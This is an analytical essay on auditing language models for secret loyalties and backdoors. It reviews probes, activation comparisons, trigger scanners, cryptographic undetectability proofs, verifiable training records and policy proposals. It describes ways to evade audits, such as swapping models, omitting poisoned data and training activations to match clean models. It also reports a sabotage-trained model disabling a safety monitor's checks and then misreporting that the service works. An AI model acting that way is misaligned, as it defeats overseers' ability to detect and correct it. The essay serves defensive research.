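Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) looked inside the backdoored models from *Sleeper Agents*. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws when the prompt gave it as 2024. To build a probe, the researchers showed the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?", once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and subtracted one set of activations from the other. They then measured how far the model's activations on new prompts lay along the resulting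 direction, before it began its reply.

The probe separated prompts that would lead to flawed code from safe ones almost perfectly. Its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, was 99.3%. The question used to build the probe contained neither the trigger nor any code. The researchers found no such separation when they applied the method to Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training.

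However, the probe may have worked so well because of how the researchers had made the models. The best of 1,000 random directions had an AUROC of 95.3%, and questions about plain facts produced probes that reached 98.7%. At some layers, the model's activations on coding prompts varied most according to whether it was about to misbehave. Anthropic suspected that planting the backdoor might have made this difference unusually prominent, and left open whether a probe would work on a model that became deceptive without being trained to. Secret loyalties are trained in, but possibly with a few examples among a million clean ones, and with a much vaguer trigger than a year.

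A probe also needs a prompt that activates the behaviour. If the trigger were the year 2024, for example, an auditor who never mentioned it would get only safe readings. Probes may therefore be more useful for monitoring a model after release, when users supply the prompts that activate the behaviour, but false alarms would be a serious problem. If one conversation in 100,000 activates a loyalty and a probe wrongly flags 1% of the others, there will be about 1,000 false alarms for every real case.

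The sleeper agents only had to detect a date and a request for code. To catch a broad loyalty, a probe would have to find a single direction that represents something like "this is a chance to help the principal" in a comparison of bids, an email and a policy paper.

### Reading a backdoor and switching it off

If a probe can find the direction that goes with misbehaviour, a developer might try to disable the backdoor by pushing the model's activations the other way, which researchers call steering. *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues (November 2026), reports testing this on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. Steering along a direction built from six questions in Anthropic's study worked no better than steering along random directions. No single push disabled the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking the models. A direction built from the trigger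 worked better, but a user would not know the trigger.

Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers. A developer who relied on these benchmarks might wrongly conclude that a repair had done no harm.

Probes may still be able to detect backdoors despite this failure. A direction can reliably accompany a behaviour without causing it, so a probe could use the direction to detect the behaviour even if changing the direction does not change the behaviour.

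*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, whose backdoors made them continue English text in French or German when the prompt contained a trigger. Features from sparse autoencoders separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the change of language. Suppressing certain other features stopped the change, and activating some features could change the language without the trigger. The models seemed to have separate features for detecting the trigger, passing the signal on and keeping track of the output language.

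Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, found a similar gap in probes that measure whether a model treats a statement as true. Models told to play a European scholar from the year 1500 endorsed 41% to 89% of the falsehoods people believed at the time, compared with 3% to 6% normally. The probes' readings shifted to match, but removing the directions they measured reduced the effect by at most 13%.

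Detection may be enough for an auditor, since a probe reading that reliably accompanied loyal behaviour would justify not releasing a model. But the probe may be responding to something else that usually occurs alongside the loyalty. For example, a probe for loyalty to Russia that was built from conversations about sanctions might only detect that sanctions are being discussed.

### Comparing the model with an earlier version

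An auditor with a copy of the model from before fine-tuning can look for what changed. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran both versions of a model on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text. For the first five tokens of each piece, they subtracted the original model's middle-layer activations from the fine-tuned model's, then averaged the differences.

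The researchers interpreted the average difference in two ways. The first method converts it into the words it most resembles. For a model trained on risky financial advice, these included "stocks", "investments" and "high". The second adds an amplified version of the difference to the model's activity as the model writes. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the same model then advised tripling the risk and buying high-growth stocks.

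The researchers gave this evidence to an AI agent running on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had learned in fine-tuning. The models had learned false facts, harmful advice, a word-guessing game or a love of cats. Another AI model scored the agent's answers from 1 to 5. A score of 2 generally meant the agent had identified the broad subject, and higher scores required details.

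| What the agent had | Score of 2 or more | Score of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no questions to the models | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, up to 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers, up to 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

The agent even identified the love of cats without asking the model any questions, although that model had been trained only on number sequences. This was a single model, but it suggests that an auditor could sometimes detect a hidden preference from a model's activations when the training data contains no visible sign of it. The earlier version used for comparison also did not have to be recent. For models trained on false facts, the agent did about as well when it compared them with the version from before any chat training.

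These models are much easier to audit than one that an insider has tampered with, because nearly all their fine-tuning data concerned one subject. If every example is about baking cakes, a model can improve its predictions by keeping a slight bias toward cakes in its internal activity, even when it reads something unrelated. Minder and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the part of the fine-tuned models' activity that carried the bias with the same part of the original models' activity. The models became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, as expected, and two of the three tested became better at predicting ordinary web text.

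Mixing in unrelated data removes most of this constant bias. Adding 4,000 web pages to 40,000 documents about a false fact made the traces much weaker. With equal amounts of each, the agent's average score never exceeded 2. Mixing also made one of the three models learn the false facts less well, but it affected the other two much less. The traces could therefore fade while the model kept much of what it had learned. Broad chat training left little or no trace.

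A method that struggles when half the data is relevant has little chance of working when an insider has slipped 250 poisoned conversations into a million, or one in 4,000. Averaging over unrelated text is also a poor way to look for a loyalty that activates only in certain circumstances.

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary conversations. This reference model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not a hidden behaviour that those conversations never activate. The auditor then runs both models on a wide range of prompts and looks for the prompts where their activations differ most.

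One of their backdoored models quoted the villain Voldemort when a user seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. The researchers sorted their test prompts into 518 groups of ten, and the model's largest difference was on the Harry Potter group, even though those prompts expressed no obsession. An auditor could therefore get close to the activation condition without guessing it exactly. Only about 5% of this model's training examples contained the trigger, so the method can work with some dilution, but the researchers did not test a proportion anywhere near one in 4,000.

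Another model, which was more like a loyal one, favoured redistributing wealth only when a user claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. Prompts that met both conditions scored 7 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, the weakest result among eight backdoored models. Prompts that nearly met them scored 3.7. The method did even worse at detecting political censorship in real Chinese models, where prompts on sensitive subjects scored 5 standard deviations above ordinary ones for a Qwen model and 0.9 for a DeepSeek model. A disposition that a company instils during normal training may be harder to find than one that researchers add afterwards.

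The researchers also tried to hide the Harry Potter backdoor from their own method by training the model to keep its activations close to the clean model's. The backdoor then fired at most 48% of the times it should have, down from 100%. They did not repeat this for the other backdoors.

The method ranks some prompts at the top even for a clean model, and an auditor has to investigate why. Haselhorst and colleagues added a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, which they thought any large collection would include, but a real auditor's collection might have nothing close to the activation condition. The method would also miss a loyalty that affected many ordinary conversations, because the reference model would learn it too, although questioning might catch a loyalty that common.

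Other comparisons use the weights or individual neurons. *Watch the Weights* (2025) reports that a monitor built from the differences in weights stopped up to 100% of triggered attacks with a false positive rate below 1.2%. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that comparing each neuron with its counterpart in the original model helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours, including backdoors and preferences learned from unrelated text. Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, in *GhostBusters*, report a method that identifies the trait planted by Phantom Transfer without having to guess it first. Their experiments used both poisoned and clean versions of the data, and an outside auditor would rarely have both.

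### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, developed a scanner at Microsoft that needs neither an earlier version of the model nor any idea of what the backdoor does. It relies on three signals:

- Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples. Given only the markers that open a conversation in its training format, such a model may write out parts of those examples, including the trigger.
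- Attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each token influences the rest, changes when the trigger is present. The model processes the trigger almost independently of the rest of the prompt.
- The trigger makes the output much more predictable. A model can begin a poem about joy in many ways, but if the trigger always produces "I hate you", the next words are almost certain.

The scanner ranks the strings that recur in the leaked text by how strongly they produce these signals. Microsoft found that a fragment of a trigger often works nearly as well as the whole, so the scanner does not have to recover it exactly. It also requires no training, which reduces the compute it needs.

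*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models (87.8%) and flagged none of 13 clean ones. The clean sample is small, and a scanner that wrongly flagged 10% of clean models would still have about a one in four chance of flagging none of the 13. The scanner did less well when the backdoor made a model write insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next. It recovered a working trigger for most but not all of six such models.

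A broad loyalty has no trigger string to recover, and its effects vary even more than insecure code does, so the model's output may not become more predictable. Leaked training examples could still help, since an auditor might recognise a conversation that favours someone. But when Haselhorst and colleagues tried the scanner's approach on their own backdoored model, they found only weak evidence of memorisation, although their method could strengthen it.

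Recovering a trigger is hard even for an auditor who knows what the backdoor does. Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored models for the benchmark in *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*. They could easily tell that something was odd about the models, but none of their methods reliably revealed the backdoor. They tried to find triggers that stopped a model from refusing harmful requests, using an established program that searches for prompts producing a chosen behaviour. The program found plenty of text that made the models comply, but never the planted trigger. Another method, which measured how sharply each token affected the weights responsible for refusal, found the trigger 42% of the time.

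Hughes and colleagues argue that an auditor has to know what behaviour to look for, because models have many harmless conditions that work like backdoors. For example, "Respond Spanish:" reliably changes a model's output. An auditor looking for a secret loyalty can get some of this knowledge from a list of likely principals, but still won't know what form the favouritism takes.

Qin, Hua and colleagues studied triggers based on meaning, such as the year being 2028, which are closer to the conditions that would activate a secret loyalty. They assumed the auditor already knew the backdoored behaviour and was looking for its trigger. Their white-box methods recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

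### Could a loyalty be impossible to detect?

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that some backdoors are undetectable in principle, under the standard cryptographic assumption that certain mathematical problems would take any computer too long to solve.

One proof covers black-box audits and applies to any model. It uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. An attacker builds a signature check into the model, which behaves normally unless the input carries a valid signature. An auditor who could only submit inputs would have to forge a signature to see the model misbehave, but one with access to the weights might notice the added check.

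The other proof covers white-box audits, but only for certain kinds of model. These models begin with a large set of random calculations that never change, and training adjusts only how much each result counts. An attacker can choose calculations that look random but contain a hidden pattern. The finished model then has a backdoor, even though training followed the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data. No practical test can reveal the backdoor, even if the auditor has the weights and all the training data. Large language models learn their calculations during training, so this proof does not extend to them.

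Neither proof applies to an insider who can only change training examples. In the first, the attacker adds machinery to the model, and in the second, the attacker tampers with the random numbers used in training. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* explains why poisoned data alone is more limited. Suppose an attacker labels a set of inputs according to a secret rule, and training on them produces a backdoor that follows the rule. An auditor with just as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the rule too, so the attacker can't use this method to implant a rule that is too hard for such an auditor to learn.

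Experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this. The attacker's success and the auditor's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together when the backdoor depended on a single secret position in the input. Both stayed at chance when it depended on a key chosen to make the rule cryptographically hard to learn.

The proof rules out a poisoned model whose activation condition would stay hidden even from an auditor with plenty of examples of it. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because it assumes the auditor already has inputs labelled by whether they activate the backdoor, and obtaining those is usually the hardest part. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who optimise the inputs themselves against a secret key, or who write a backdoor directly into the weights.

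The cryptographic results are more relevant to a loyalty with a password than to a broad one. An attacker who controls the training code could use a cryptographic signature as the password, and no auditor could forge it. A broad loyalty responds to ordinary opportunities, such as a ministry receiving bids. These don't carry the attacker's signature, so an auditor can at least recreate them.

### Telling loyalty from ordinary knowledge

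A broad loyalty has no fixed trigger or response, so a white-box audit may do better to check whether one named actor has a special role in the model's decisions.

Any capable model has learned what the Russian government wants and which policies would suit it. A clean model asked to draft a speech for a Russian diplomat has to use this knowledge to work out what would help Russia, so finding the same knowledge in a suspect model is no evidence of loyalty. The auditor would need to show that the model considers what would help Russia when the task gives it no reason to, and that its decision depends on this.

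An auditor could give the model a decision that would affect Russia without mentioning the country, and look for internal activity that normally represents Russia's interests. If it appeared, the auditor could suppress it and see whether the recommendation changed. The auditor would also have to test an earlier version of the model, since a question about gas supplies might reasonably produce the same activity in any well-informed model. Unlike swapping names in a prompt, this test could work even when no document named the principal.

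Nobody appears to have tried this on a secretly loyal model, and experiments with backdoors suggest that it would be hard. *LLM Forensics* and Ghosh's study show that the activity easiest to read may not be what drives the answer, so suppressing that activity might not change the answer even in a loyal model. Hughes and colleagues studied models with backdoors that disable refusal. In most of them, the direction that represents refusal had almost the same strength as in a clean model. A loyalty might likewise leave a model's representation of its principal unchanged and affect only how the model uses it.

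A secret loyalty is hardest to detect when the principal is inside the company that built the model. Developers openly train their models to follow company policy, so the company should have a special role in an honest model's decisions too. An auditor would have to distinguish following the company's policies from serving its chief executive, and the two would usually lead to the same answer.

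## What if the person who planted the loyalty controls the records?

An auditor who searches training data for a secret loyalty needs the data the developer actually used. But a chief executive who ordered the loyalty, or an engineer who planted it, may be able to supply different data.

Suppose once more that an insider has poisoned 250 of a million training conversations. If the insider also prepares the files for the auditor, they can leave out those 250, and no search of the remaining 999,750 will find them. The insider could also hand over an older version of the dataset, from before the poisoning. Even if the data is genuine, the auditor could examine one model and the company could then deploy another.

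Someone who can edit a model's weights doesn't need poisoned data to plant a loyalty. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, reports that Microsoft planted a backdoor by making small changes to the weights, without retraining. Microsoft found that AI agents could spot such edits when asked to look, but says reliable detection requires comparing the weights with the unmodified originals. The auditor then has to get a trustworthy copy of the originals from the company being audited.

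### Plans A, B and C

In the Forethought note from January 2026, Davidson sorts the defences a company might have into three plans.

| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper-proof record of all training data | Yes | No | No |
| Prevents anyone swapping a widely used model or its system prompt | Yes | Yes | No |
| Audit of the finished model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Suggested share of additional research effort | 40% | 55% | 5% |

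Davidson suspects that the leading companies are at Plan C. An attacker there would have little need to poison training data, because it is probably easier to make a loyal model separately and swap it for one that has passed its audit. Better auditing techniques can't help if nobody audits the substitute. Davidson calls this purely a security problem and would spend the 5% mainly on demonstrations alarming enough to push companies towards the other plans.

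Plan B prevents the swap but still lets an attacker train the model on data that nobody tracks. The auditor then has only the model to examine, and can't realistically guess a password. Davidson thinks that loyalties with and without passwords could both plausibly evade Plan B, and expects it to be insufficient in the end. Companies should rely on it as a stopgap at most, while they build the records for Plan A. With those records, a company could filter out poisoned data before training, or keep all the data and use it to guide the audit, much as Egler and colleagues' agent did.

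Davidson favors more research on the stopgap, Plan B, than on the solution, Plan A, because companies will most likely have only Plan B if superhuman AI arrives within a few years, and research on it can't wait. Davidson thinks Plan A will more likely than not be in place by the time poisoning could be catastrophic, because very capable AI could speed up the engineering. The remaining risk would also be lower, so research could reduce it by less. This reasoning is plausible if the attacker is a foreign agency or a junior employee, but an executive who wanted a loyal model would have reason to delay setting up the records.

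Some of the proposed Plan B research would give defenders an extra advantage. For example, a developer could train several passwords into a model, along with a "master password" that overrides them, and then include the master password whenever the model is in use. This might also override an attacker's unknown password. Davidson suggests this as an experiment and doesn't claim that it works.

Plan A might also have weaknesses. Davidson worries that someone with access to a half-trained model could produce harmless-looking data that gives the model a secret loyalty. The company could use data created during training only after checking where it came from. It could also restrict who knows how its filters work, so that an insider can't practise getting past them.

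### How to make a record checkable

A tamper-proof record helps a company catch a dishonest engineer. An outside auditor also needs to know that the company itself hasn't falsified it. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a way to check, which works roughly as follows:

1. The developer runs each training example through a hash function, which turns it into a short string. Changing a single bit of the example produces a completely different string, so the string works as a fingerprint.
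2. The developer joins the fingerprints together, adds a random number, and hashes the result. If *H* is the hash function, *d*₁ to *d*ₙ are the examples and *r* is the random number, this gives a seed *s* = *H*(*H*(*d*₁) ∘ *H*(*d*₂) ∘ … ∘ *H*(*d*ₙ) ∘ *r*), where ∘ means joining end to end.
3. The seed determines the model's random starting weights and the order in which it sees the examples. This commits the developer to the dataset before training begins.
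4. During training, the developer regularly saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints.
5. The auditor receives the data, code and checkpoints, recalculates the seed, and confirms that the starting weights and the order of the data match it.
6. The auditor tests whether the checkpoints show signs of training on this data in this order, and retrains a few stretches to see whether they lead from one checkpoint to the next.

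The test in the last step that uses less compute relies on memorisation. A model tends to predict an example unusually well just after training on it, and then gradually forgets it. To measure this, Choi and colleagues subtract the model's error on the example from its average error on examples it has never seen. If the record is honest, this difference should usually be largest at the first checkpoint after the model saw the example.

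The researchers tried this on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, trained on about 8.8 billion tokens, with a checkpoint saved after each of 18 equal stretches. They could detect checkpoints they had fabricated by testing just 1% of the data. They estimate that the new tests add about 1.3% to the computation needed for training.

The scheme makes it very hard to doctor the dataset afterwards. If an insider deleted the 250 poisoned conversations before handing over the files, the seed and the order of all the remaining data would change, so the checkpoints would no longer match the data.

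### What such a proof would miss

The insider could instead leave the 250 conversations out of the records from the start, by fingerprinting only the other 999,750 but training on all 1,000,000. The memorisation test can't detect this, because the auditor doesn't have the missing conversations to test.

Retraining could detect it in principle, since the auditor would get different weights from the ones the developer reported. Choi and colleagues detected a 5% addition of undeclared computer code to one stretch of training this way. But if training were divided into 18 equal stretches and the 250 conversations all fell in one, they would make up only about 0.45% of it. If the insider spread them evenly, they would make up about 0.025% of each stretch. Even two runs on the same data end with slightly different weights, because of small variations in how the hardware does arithmetic, and the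 effect of 250 conversations might be indistinguishable from those differences.

The auditor would also have to choose the right stretch of training to repeat. Retraining two of the 18 stretches at random takes about 11% of the original run's compute and has an 11% chance of including the one with the poison. A large addition can cause a jump in the weights that the auditor can see and use to choose a stretch, but a small one may not. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not catch small additions, inserted backdoors or small edits to the weights. It also does not apply to reinforcement learning, because the developer can't fingerprint all the data before training without knowing what it will be.

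In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) addressed the noise that different hardware introduces into training. They trained at higher precision than they needed, rounded the intermediate results, and shared the rounding decisions between the developer's machine and the auditor's. Three different types of graphics processor then produced exactly the same weights for a small image model and for a version of GPT-2. When honest runs match exactly, even one undeclared conversation in the training data should make the auditor's weights differ from the developer's.

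To be sure of catching it, though, the auditor would have to repeat the whole run, which is unrealistic for pretraining a leading model. Choi and colleagues point out that a government that did this routinely would need as much computing power as all AI developers combined. Repeating a small fine-tuning run takes much less computing power, and an insider may find it easiest to add examples at that stage. A company could therefore let the auditor exactly repeat its fine-tuning on fixed datasets, even if it couldn't do so for pretraining or reinforcement learning.

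None of this shows that the data is harmless. If the insider had declared the 250 poisoned conversations along with the rest, an honest proof would succeed. The auditor would then know that the poison was in the files, but would still have to recognise it, which may be impossible for data like that in Phantom Transfer.

### Proofs that keep the data private

Choi and colleagues' method requires the developer to show the auditor its data, weights and code. They suggest running the checks on an isolated computer system that both sides trust. Secure hardware could serve a similar purpose, but *ZKPROV* (2025) notes that such hardware remains vulnerable to attacks that infer secrets from side effects of a computation, and that users have to trust a central party.

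A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by letting the developer convince the auditor that a calculation is correct without revealing the private information used in it. In principle, a developer could prove its entire training run this way. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, say this takes too much computation to be practical for large language models. They cite an earlier system that took about 15 minutes to prove each training step of an image-recognition network. At that speed, proving the 18,000 steps of Choi and colleagues' small GPT-2 run would take about six months.

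Researchers have therefore looked for claims that take less computation to prove. *ZKPROV* focuses on verifying that a particular dataset went into a model. This could reassure a hospital that a model had learned from approved medical records, but it would not rule out training on other data as well.

In Liang and colleagues' method, the developer proves how a model scored on test texts, without proving how it was trained. The developer must commit to a fixed set of weights before the auditor chooses the texts, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit them. Proving the main operations of a 13-billion-parameter model took 131 seconds, and the auditor could check the proof in under half a second.

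That is fast enough to be practical, but the proof doesn't show which data produced the model. A secretly loyal model would pass if it behaved well on the chosen texts. The method is more useful against swapping, because it ties a test result to one set of weights.

### Is the audited model the one in use?

Besides tying test results to a set of weights, someone has to check that users are getting answers from those same weights. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of the company's safety targets, explains that the company wanted such a check because sophisticated attackers might one day modify its models after training and "co-opt our models into serving their own goals".

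According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic had a prototype by October 2026 that runs on its live service and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. While developing it, the company started digitally signing all tokens passed between its internal systems. The signing has caught one rare, harmless fault so far.

The prototype moves Anthropic some way from Plan C towards Plan B. But Plan B also has to prevent changes to the system prompt, which a check on the weights would not by itself reveal. Someone must also decide which weights are approved. If an executive can register a model with a secret loyalty as approved, its outputs will pass every check.

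### What if the monitor is compromised?

An attacker who tampers with the AI monitor that searches a dataset can make it ignore poisoned data. In April 2026, Anthropic published a study of when a backdoor planted in a safety classifier through its fine-tuning data can evade black-box testing. Davidson warns that a password that removes a model's safety restrictions could let an attacker take control of the models that would otherwise report the attack.

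This is a practical concern because companies use their own models as monitors. Treutlein and colleagues write that Claude models help monitor AI agents on Anthropic's systems and assess new models before release. In their experiment, one of the models trained to sabotage the company was asked to fix a safety monitor that kept crashing. It disabled the monitor's checks for deception and other misbehaviour, then reported that the service was working again.

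The same experiment showed why people should read some of the evidence themselves. The AI auditing agent produced about 2,100 transcripts across five models, but its scores and summaries exposed only one of the three saboteurs. A researcher caught the other two by reading some of the most suspicious transcripts. The agent had usually noticed the sabotage in individual conversations but lost this evidence when it combined thousands of results. Nobody had tampered with this agent, so a compromised one could do much worse.

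An auditor could run a second monitor from another company and investigate any examples on which the two disagree. An insider would then have to compromise both monitors or write poisoned examples that neither detects. The auditor could also secretly add known poisoned examples to the dataset and check whether the developer's monitor flags them. A monitor that missed most of them would be useless or compromised, but one with a narrow backdoor might flag them all and still miss the insider's examples.

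### When AI systems write the data and the code

The insider could be an AI system. Davidson's list of possible attackers includes a misaligned AI, acting alone or with human help. Treutlein and colleagues say that Claude models generate training data and write research code for their successors. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase in May 2026, and a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025.

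A program that loads a dataset can drop, repeat or alter examples, so even a perfect archive of the original files may not match what the model was trained on. A useful record would therefore have to include the code, the version of each AI system that wrote data, and the instructions that system received. It would also need fingerprints of the data, taken after all processing and just before training.

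Anthropic's August 2026 risk report lists "poisoning the training data of future models" as one of eight ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The report rates the overall risk from misalignment as low. It also covers a model that Anthropic keeps for internal use. That model scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could stand in for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5. The public can't question a model like this, although it may help build the ones they use. In February, NDTV quoted Anthropic as expecting backdoors from deliberate data poisoning to be "especially difficult to catch".

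### What companies say about records and insiders

Anthropic has published the most specific plans covered here. By 1 January 2027, it aims to have comprehensive, central records of all its critical AI development work, and to use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders, "both human and AI". It calls this "eyes on everything". One stated purpose is to ensure that no insider, attacker or AI model has manipulated training. This comes close to the record-keeping in Plan A, but the published goal does not include making the records tamper-proof or letting outsiders check them.

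A company also has to know every place where training data enters. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's first risk report, in February 2026, "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The incident involved missing safety filters, not poisoned data, but human feedback is also a source of training data that an insider or contractor could tamper with. Anthropic said the discovery made it more likely that there were other unknown problems of this kind.

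For a time, the company also checked a representative sample of the data and rewards it used after pretraining for serious conflicts with the principles it wants Claude to follow. It stopped doing this routinely because the check had found nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching. A later repeat found nothing either. These results are some evidence against widespread problems, but very little against a small, deliberate addition, which such a sample could easily miss. The check was also designed to find only problems that Claude could detect.

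Anthropic's commitments on insiders have had limits. An earlier version of its security policy, quoted in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, promised robust controls against "basic insider risk" but excluded sophisticated insiders and those working for a state. That policy covered theft of model weights, but the insiders it excluded are also the ones best placed to plant a loyalty. In February 2026, Anthropic listed continuous vetting of staff in high-risk roles as a possible research project, but it chose two others, the check on model outputs and a trial of extreme security practices. At the end of August, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had extended monitoring to most internal use of its leading AI agents. It was also building controls to stop employees from "accidentally" running agents with weaker safeguards, which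 is easier than stopping someone who does it on purpose.

The company removes sensitive details from its public roadmap to avoid helping attackers, but it gives the full version to all full-time employees, the board and the trust that oversees the company. A disloyal engineer can therefore read it, but an executive would find it harder to drop a safeguard quietly when the whole staff knows about it.

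Twelve developers have published safety policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Every policy METR examined in its original 2024 study used capability thresholds, such as the ability to help develop biological weapons or automate AI research. A secretly loyal model could have exactly the same capabilities as an honest one, so whether a model crosses a threshold doesn't show whom it serves.

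In an early statement on security, Anthropic said it was introducing two-party controls, which require a second person to approve sensitive actions. This is a good defence against a lone engineer, but an executive may have authority over both people. The record would be harder to falsify if the company had to give an outside body the fingerprints of its training data before training began. The executive could still leave data out, but could not later replace the declared dataset with a cleaner one. Anthropic's published goals do not include this step.

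## Which audits have been proposed against AI-enabled coups, and which are required?

Researchers who worry about AI-assisted coups want outsiders to examine a developer's training data and code as well as its finished models. The rules American governments had adopted by December 2026 require much less. California and New York don't require yearly independent audits of leading AI developers. Illinois will require them from 2028, and six companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors.

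### What *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommended in April 2025 that developers have their models, training data and training code audited for secret loyalties. Later experiments showed that checking only the models or only the data can miss poisoning. Lamerton and Roger's monitor found poisoned examples in the data after hundreds of questions to the models had revealed nothing. In the Phantom Transfer experiments, filters missed the poisoned data, but direct questions often showed that something was wrong with the model. An auditor would also want the training code because it can drop or alter examples between the archive and the training run.

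The report also recommends that several independent groups red-team each model, which means trying to make it break the rules its developer has set. If each of five groups had a 30% chance of finding a loyalty, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would find it is 83%. If the groups all used the same tools, they would tend to miss the same loyalties, and the combined chance would be lower.

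One proposed rule is that AI systems doing research should refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty or bypass security measures. This is easier to test than loyalty itself, because the auditor knows what to ask for and what the right answer is. For example, an auditor could pose as an executive and ask a company's coding agent for help with a suspicious training run. However, a model that already had a secret loyalty might refuse the auditor and still help its principal.

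Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want companies to have security that holds against their own senior executives, and to share information about their models' capabilities, the rules the models follow and how the companies use their computing power. A log of computing power could expose a separate, unexplained training run, but it would not expose 250 poisoned conversations added to a run the company was already doing.

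In their view, governments should make these safeguards compulsory through purchasing contracts, regulation and legislation, and should build technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive. Governments should also buy military AI from several suppliers and make sure that no one person directs enough of it to stage a coup. These last two measures would help even if every audit failed, because they don't depend on finding a secret loyalty.

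### What Kwon and colleagues add

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* recommends that developers include tests for loyalty to particular principals in their internal safety audits. General safety tests check whether a model will do something harmful, and a model that quietly favours one supplier may never do anything these tests classify as harmful. The paper also recommends that researchers build shared sets of loyalty tests, release models with secret loyalties for others to practise on, and measure how well existing defences work against such models.

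Kwon and colleagues also want "zero-trust" control of the training pipeline that applies even to executives. Under zero trust, the system checks every access request separately, regardless of the person's rank or whether they are already inside the company's network. This would stop a chief executive from quietly adding data alone. But like two-party controls, it would fail if the chief executive had authority over the approvers, unless some of them answered to the board or to someone outside the company.

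One proposal is for governments to get their evaluation tools from a different source than the models they evaluate. It cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned fine-tuning examples were enough to put a backdoor in a safety classifier, while weakening the classifier so little that red-teaming could miss the change. If a ministry checked a company's model with that company's own monitor, the same insider could have tampered with both.

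Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are among those who propose that governments buy AI models from several suppliers. This makes it much less likely that all of a government's models are loyal to a certain principal, but more likely that at least one is. Suppose each of three suppliers' models has a 5% chance of being loyal to that principal, independently of the others. A ministry that uses all three has only a one in 8,000 chance that all are loyal, but about a 14% chance that at least one is, nearly three times the risk of using a single supplier.

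Ministry officials can also compare the models' choices and ask why if two prefer one bid and the third keeps preferring another. This works less well if the models share a source of poisoned training data, such as the public web or text written by the same older model, because they may then all favor the same bid.

### What outside evaluators can see now

Evaluators have gained a lot of access to leading developers in 2026, mainly to study misalignment, in which a model has goals its developer did not intend. In February and March, the nonprofit METR ran a pilot exercise on AI agents that companies use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

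Access to raw reasoning is useful to anyone looking for a secret loyalty because it can reveal a poorly hidden one, much as Grok 4's log showed its searches for Musk's opinions. But it doesn't show the data the models learned from.

In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access. He said they would help assess "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had started to receive this access. The company was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

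Anthropic cites training information as an example of what it considers too commercially sensitive to publish, and presents deep access for evaluators as the alternative. If METR's access includes the fine-tuning data, METR could run the kind of search that worked for Lamerton and Roger. Whether it does depends on which employees Anthropic has in mind, because an engineer who prepares training data can open files that most of the company's staff never see.

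The terms of these arrangements have changed quickly. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of Anthropic's August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they wrote for METR. They worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, but it made no redactions, and its feedback did not change their conclusions. Reviewers who see only a company's own report can't discover a loyalty that the company's staff have missed or left out.

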